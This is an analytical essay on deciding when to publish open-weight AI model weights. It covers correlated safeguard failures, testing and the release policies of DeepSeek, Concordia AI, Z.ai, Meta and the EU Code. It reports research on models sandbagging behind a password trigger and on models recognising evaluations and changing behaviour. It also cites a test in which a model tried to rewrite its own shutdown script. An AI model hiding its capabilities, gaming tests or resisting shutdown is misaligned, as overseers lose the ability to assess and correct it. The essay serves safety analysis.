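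Adversarial fine-tuning is useful before release because it tests the model as if the other safeguards had already failed. If it would be acceptable for anyone to have the fine-tuned model, the developer's decision does not depend on refusals, filters and account bans, so it does not need to know how often they fail together.

The drawback is that the decision now depends almost entirely on the quality of that test. If attackers can make a more capable copy than the testers did, the developer has no other safeguard. The test is also strict, so it may rule out publishing a model that would be safe enough as a hosted product. Researchers and small companies would then lose the benefits of open weights.

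### Capability gained after release

Testers can only examine a model with the tools and training methods available at the time. After the weights are published, somebody may write better software for running the model as an agent, collect better training data or invent a new way to train it. The model can then do more than it could in any of the tests. If the developer based access tiers or holding periods on those tests, it chose them for a weaker model and can't repeat them now that the weights are public.

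Such gains are plausible because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. In February 2025, for example, researchers released the s1 dataset, about 1,000 worked examples for training models to reason at length before answering. People could use it on models that developers had finished testing and published the year before.

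New post-training alone raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. People who had the GLM-5.2 weights might therefore have been able to make the model much more dangerous with further training, although few could match Z.ai's data and expertise.

A developer can allow for later gains in capability by leaving a safety margin. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and testing again after any material change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release. Retesting works well before publication. After publication, the results can warn defenders, but the developer cannot recall the weights.

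Nobody knows how large the margin should be. If a developer will not publish a model that could ever score above 50 on ExploitBench, and it expects later gains as large as Z.ai's 30 points, it would have to reject any model scoring above 20, including GLM-5.2. A margin that wide would block many useful releases, and it might be unnecessary if defenders also improve or if equally capable models are available by the time the gain occurs. The margin matters most for a model well ahead of the open alternatives.

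### Testers who miss the same capability

If a developer's staff use simple prompts and basic tools, they may not bring out a dangerous capability. The developer may then give outside testers the same copy of the model, the same tools and only a few weeks. If the outside testers find nothing either, both groups have missed the capability for the same reason.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows that testers can easily miss a hidden capability. One team trained models to sandbag, or conceal what they could do, by underperforming unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to work out which models were sandbagging. In its first phase, it read the models' transcripts, tried different prompts and checked their internal signals for deception, but misclassified all but one of the models.

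The first team had built those models to fool testers, so a typical release candidate may be easier to assess. But according to the paper, developers can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Training a model to stop refusing openly may leave it giving worse answers than it could. This would undermine adversarial fine-tuning, because testers might mistake a compliant but underperforming copy for the worst case. Running general benchmarks on the altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would catch a general decline but could miss one limited to dangerous subjects.

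The best remedy is to use testers with different methods. One group might prompt the model, another might train it further, and a third might change its internal signals. The developer can also withhold its own conclusions until outside testers finish, so that they do not skip the areas its staff considered safe.

Seemingly different testers may still make the same mistakes, particularly if they use AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents running 23 models. Many of the programs failed in the same cases. In a larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, covering 224 problems and 12 models, a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Using test agents from several AI companies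 is therefore a weak way to get variety.

Testing a model in more varied ways increases the security risk, because retraining it or altering its internal signals requires deep access. Each new test group makes a leak more likely unless it works on the developer's own machines.

### Models that recognise tests

Many language models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model performs worse or behaves better when it recognises a test, several test groups could clear it for the same reason, even if they used different questions.

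*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked the models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each developer of closed models did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, the results show how well models can recognise a test when prompted, but not how often they notice one unprompted or change their behaviour.

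Smaller open-weight models are worse at recognizing evaluations. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Part of this ability was probably familiarity with the format of benchmark questions, because the best score fell to 0.622 on prompts that separated format from purpose.

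The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The models may simply become more careful after any warning that the answer matters, not just when they expect to be observed.

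Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives stronger evidence of an effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that their researchers saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being tested. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

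*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The problem would be harder to detect in a model that recognised tests without saying so.

Early access may help, because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. A developer would benefit most from partners who use the model for their own projects, since the model may recognise further benchmarks as tests too. For open weights, hidden ability is a bigger concern than misleadingly good behaviour, because an attacker can retrain the model to behave differently.

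Developers can also try to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Any developer with the weights could attempt this, but Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves. Li and colleagues recommend a simpler step, reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Readers can then see which results to doubt, but not how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test.

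### Competitive pressure

Testing a model and holding back its weights are very different safeguards, but a single decision can weaken both. Suppose a rival announces that it will publish a similar model next week. The same managers decide how long to test and how long to hold, and either delay could lose them customers, so they cut testing from six weeks to two and cancel the hold. The testers then miss more problems, and nobody has time to find those problems before the weights are released.

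Bengio and colleagues argue that companies which delay a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious ones. They expect governments to face a similar trade-off if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. The record of past releases gives this argument about incentives mixed support. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 despite strong competition. But Z.ai's extra safety evaluation took place during the same two weeks as its hold, so publishing early would have shortened both.

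Competition may also make the remaining safeguards more alike. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the cheapest techniques shared the most failure conditions, so a developer that keeps only its cheapest safeguards may have both fewer safeguards and less variety among them.

One remedy is to give separate people authority over testing and release. A safety board could decide when testing is complete, while managers choose a release date but cannot overrule the board. DeepSeek's separate approval for publishing weights partly does this. But a board that relies on the release team's reports will repeat the team's mistakes, and members paid by the company may feel the same pressure as its managers. A board also cannot stop a rival from publishing. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could better afford expensive safety techniques because they do not face the same commercial pressure.

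### Do extra safeguards make developers overconfident?

All these remedies take time or money, and some delay useful models. Developers can run several at once, for instance by improving security while outside groups test the model. Holding periods and safety margins are harder to defend because they only postpone or prevent a release.

People may become careless when they know another safeguard comes after theirs. Reviewers can also trust a safeguard too much after it passes a weak test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that the usual evaluations of refusal training can make it seem more durable than it is.

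Safeguards that are only partly independent can be worth having even if they make people somewhat less careful. In the release example, adding monitored access to the tests cuts the share of dangerous models missed from 10% to 5.8%, even with the common cause. If testers relaxed because they expected early users to catch their mistakes, some of this benefit would disappear. But the testers would have to miss about 37% of dangerous models, instead of 10%, before the developer was worse off than with careful testing alone.

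Overconfidence does more harm when it affects the choice of which models to publish. Suppose the developer accepts a risk of 1 in 500 per release. If it assumes that its three safeguards fail independently, it will publish models with up to a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it accounts for the common cause, the limit should be about 7%. The developer should keep all three safeguards, because removing one would increase the risk of every release without correcting this mistake. But it should decide whether its tests are good enough as if they were the only safeguard.

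## What release policies require before weights are published

Some developers have written policies on what must happen before they publish a model's weights. These policies are good evidence of what a developer has promised, and outsiders can quote them if it does something else. They are weaker evidence of what the developer will do, because developers mostly write the policies themselves, can change them, and judge their own compliance.

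Twenty companies had agreed to publish policies on severe AI risks, but only 12 had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 12 included Meta but no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 such policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. They note that new laws increasingly build these policies into reporting requirements. This makes precise wording more important, because a company can comply with a vague policy whatever it does. For a weight release, a useful policy would state how much residual risk the developer accepts, who decides, and how the developer accounts for the possibility that safeguards fail together.

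### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model at the time and with the leading closed models available through an API.

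The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers. The table combines accounts from IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and the business magazine Inc. Russia. A red line is an outcome the company treats as unacceptable.

| Tier | The model's capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine checks |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
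| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall benchmark scores could therefore reach the top tier for cyberattacks alone. This rule is sensible because a model that is weak at chemistry can still help an attacker break into a network.

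DeepSeek will also test candidates for open release with its service-level safeguards switched off. An evaluation by Concordia AI about a week before the policy appeared found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active, ChinaTechNews reports. The 40% figure is the relevant one for a decision about releasing weights.

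Neither TechNode nor IT之家 mentions adversarial fine-tuning, so DeepSeek's tests may miss what an attacker could get from a model by retraining it.

At the top tier, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin between the residual risk and its red lines. This requirement comes closest to stating an acceptable level of risk, but neither outlet gives a figure for the margin. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek documents the margin internally, so outsiders may never see the evidence for it.

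If DeepSeek cannot show a margin, it can postpone the release, offer a different version or limit some of the model's capabilities, according to Inc. Russia. Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. A reduction made after the main training phase may not last.

DeepSeek's ethics committee makes the decision on an L2 model. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the committee will have at least seven members and that the company will review the policy at least once a year. The policy allows outside experts on the committee, which would make it more independent, but doesn't require them.

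The tiers also allow one testing error to bypass several safeguards at once. If weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than the best open alternative, DeepSeek will put it in L1, where it can skip the red-line analysis and the committee. As an invented example, suppose DeepSeek develops 100 dangerous models that belong in L3, but its tests put 10 of them in L1, where the routine checks miss the danger. If the red-line analysis misses 5% of the other 90, DeepSeek would publish about 15 dangerous models. A perfect red-line analysis would reduce that only to 10.

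Testing every candidate without guardrails before assigning a tier would make this mistake less likely. TechNode describes the test as a requirement for open-weight candidates in general, which would include models in the lowest tier, while IT之家 lists it as a condition for L2.

DeepSeek's record gives some reason to wait for evidence that it will follow the policy. In December 2025, Transformer reported that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing V3.2, an open-weight model that it described as only slightly behind the best US ones. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* reports that as recently as July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models. The new policy makes that promise conditional. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not yet announced that it will withhold any particular model.

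### The zones proposed by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as guidance for developers in general, not a set of commitments by Z.ai. It covers only models near the frontier. Under the framework, developers estimate the risk of a release and place the model in one of three zones.

In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and maliciously modified versions of it, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example by giving it to vetted researchers or offering it through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer suspends its release.

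Developers choose the zone by weighing the framework's four factors together: the deployment environment, the threat source (which may be a criminal, a careless user or a flaw in the model), the capability that makes a harm possible, and society's resilience to that harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The framework sets a lower capability threshold for open weights because publication worsens two of those factors. People can run the model anywhere without oversight, and the developer cannot exclude any group of users. Developers must also judge a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after further training.

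A model may be acceptable as a hosted service but not as published weights. Suppose 100 people a year would succeed in misusing a model if nothing stopped them, and the developer will tolerate 10. On a hosted service, filters and account bans stop 95 of them, which leaves five. If the developer publishes the weights, all 100 can succeed. To stay within its limit, the developer would have to publish a weaker model that no more than 10 people a year could misuse without hosted safeguards.

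The framework contains no such number. It recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, which lets developers consider circumstances but makes their conclusions hard to check. Two careful reviewers could both follow the framework and put the same model in different zones.

Under the framework, a model that is safe enough for a resilient society may be too dangerous for a poorly prepared one. But people everywhere can download published weights, so a developer in a country with good defences would have to consider countries with much weaker ones. This could rule out many models that would be safe enough for its own country.

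The yellow zone also leaves open how a staged release should end. Its restrictions make the risk tolerable, but publishing the weights removes most of them. The model must therefore move into the green zone before the last stage, for example because defenders have repaired the relevant flaws or because new tests show that the first estimate overstated the risk. Otherwise, a schedule that ends in publication only delays an unacceptable risk.

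The framework leaves the decision to the developer's own risk committees and review boards, and allows different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. It recommends outside audits for models that exceed the closed frontier. Z.ai publishes frontier weights itself, so it has an interest in how strictly others apply this guidance. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, although Z.ai announced the date for publishing the weights before it finished its safety evaluation.

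The framework treats correlated failure mainly as a problem for companies that build on open models. If many products use the same base model, a flaw in it can make them all fail together, and the original developer cannot force anyone to install a fix. The framework does not apply this reasoning to a developer's tests, access tiers and holding period. It does warn that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open weights than for hosted models, and it says developers should reflect this when they report and use the estimates.

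DeepSeek's policy is broader in one respect, because Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control out of their discussion of how publication increases risk. They see no substantial evidence that publication increases this particular risk, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI's own shutdown test may be a first piece of that evidence, since the model resisted shutdown more than three times as often without the provider's guardrails. However, a single kind of test on one company's model cannot settle the question.

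### Meta's policy and the EU Code

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based its limits on outcomes rather than comparisons with other models. Meta committed not to release a model that would give significant help towards a catastrophic attack unless it first reduced the risk. It would stop developing a model that "uniquely" enabled such an attack if it could not reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" introduces a test of marginal risk, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that attackers could carry out with tools they already have. Senior managers made the final decision, and the framework did not define "significant" numerically.

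Meta's newer policy is the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite it as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. This admission from a company that has published weights for years is useful because it means that managing risk depends mostly on the decision made before release.

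Developers also have legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their models pose what it calls systemic risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers of openly licensed models that pose this risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

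An open-weight developer can collect incident reports from customers, researchers and hosting sites, but criminals who run the model privately will not report their own misuse. Requiring developers to test a model before release is therefore likely to do more good than requiring them to report incidents afterwards.

The Code also requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Few existing safeguards could meet that standard once a model's weights are published, so in practice an open-weight developer would probably have to show that the model is acceptable without them.

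The Code leaves each company to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. METR (2025) has published a sample policy, based mainly on the Code, with sections on how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, when it expects its models to reach higher risk tiers, and how it checks that its safeguards work. The company makes the first decision and the European Commission's AI Office supervises it, which gives an outside body more power than DeepSeek's policy or the guidance from Concordia AI and Z.ai does. But the Code has no standard method for estimating how often safeguards fail together, so a company could still multiply separate failure rates without justifying the assumption that the failures are independent.

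In METR's sample, how well a developer must protect its weights depends partly on which open-weight models are already available, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than a free one. Under the Code, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's responsibilities. This may restrain a business that retrains a model for sale, but not an anonymous group that removes the model's refusals and posts the result.

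Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that refuses is still subject to the AI Act and has to show compliance in some other way.

### Marginal risk as the test for release

Supporters of marginal risk as the test for release argue that withholding a model protects no one if a stronger one is already free to download, because an attacker will use the stronger one. Withholding the weaker model, they say, only hurts people who wanted it for its price, its licence or its ability in a particular language. DeepSeek's L1 tier follows this reasoning.

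Critics reply that small increases in risk add up. For example, if five releases each raised the risk by 10% over the previous level, the total risk would end up about 61% above its original level (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

The calculation assumes that each release is more capable than the last. Suppose instead that the five models have similar capabilities and each would have raised the original risk by 10% on its own. The first release raises the risk by 10%, and the other four add little because an attacker needs only one of them. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to compare each new model with those already available. Concordia AI and Z.ai report that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

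A rule like DeepSeek's L1, which covers models weaker than the strongest open one, avoids part of the problem because these models do not raise the maximum capability people can download. But a weaker model can still raise the risk if it is easier to use. A slightly weaker model that runs on a laptop may help far more attackers than a stronger one that needs a server. And if a rival publishes a model beyond DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could put its own slightly weaker model in L1, where the reported conditions include no red-line analysis.

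The upper limit of the L2 tier is the global frontier, which rises as closed models improve. The same model might need a documented safety margin in the spring but only committee approval by the winter. The red-line analysis should keep this from going too far, but only if DeepSeek's red lines are specific and don't change.

Using closed models as a baseline can also understate marginal risk. Filters and account bans may keep attackers from using some of a closed model's capabilities, so an open-weight model with the same capabilities could still add a large risk. A fair comparison would use what attackers can get from the closed model, including by bypassing its safeguards with known methods.

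Critics could ask developers to measure the total against a fixed starting point instead. If the limit were 25% above the level at the start of the year, the first two releases in the example would bring the total to 21% and the third would exceed the limit at 33%. But the third developer would then be unable to publish a model no worse than the first two because others had used up the allowance, which would reward companies for releasing early. A developer acting alone also cannot stop its rivals from exceeding the limit.

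A fixed limit also has to account for improving defences. If defenders reduced the risk by about 9% between releases, they would cancel out each 10% increase and the total risk would stay level. Concordia AI and Z.ai account for both trends. They want developers to regularly review whether growing capabilities have changed the appropriate threshold, and they count stronger defences as resilience.

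Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release decision changes, but a developer could pass a marginal-risk test every time while total risk rose to a level nobody would have accepted at the start. Models that add new capabilities therefore still need a limit on absolute risk, even if it is hard to set. The marginal test is probably enough for a near copy of an existing model.

### Who should have to prove what

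Companies that favour open weights have made security part of their case. In July 2026, Nvidia announced an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite the announcement to argue that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own systems when they look for flaws or respond to an attack. They also cite it to argue that open weights help new companies compete with a few rich ones.

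DeepSeek also cites the benefits of openness for research and outside scrutiny, and says its policy manages risks without treating openness itself as a risk. Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models, businesses that keep confidential data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others. Attackers could switch too, so a company that adopts a strict rule alone may lose users while reducing the total risk very little.

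Those who want stricter conditions stress that published weights cannot be withdrawn. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones in capability but far behind in safety. On this view, rapid improvement calls for more caution, because developers have less time to discover a model's dangers before releasing it irreversibly.

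*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes basing openness on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Developers would have to provide evidence of safety before each expansion of access.

The two sides disagree mostly about who should bear the burden of proof. Supporters of open weights would publish a model unless someone shows that it adds serious risk, while those who want stricter conditions would withhold it until the developer shows that it is safe enough. DeepSeek's policy sets a presumption in favour of publishing in L1 and against it in L3. This is a reasonable compromise, since a mistake about a frontier model is likely to do more harm than one about a model that many others already surpass.

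A release requirement works only if outsiders can tell whether the developer has met it. Actualno's article cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies in recent years. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the others may have been small models that needed little testing, and some companies may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek already promises to document its safety margin for L3 models. Publishing that document, with any dangerous details removed, would take little extra work and would let others check the reasoning before the weights are released.
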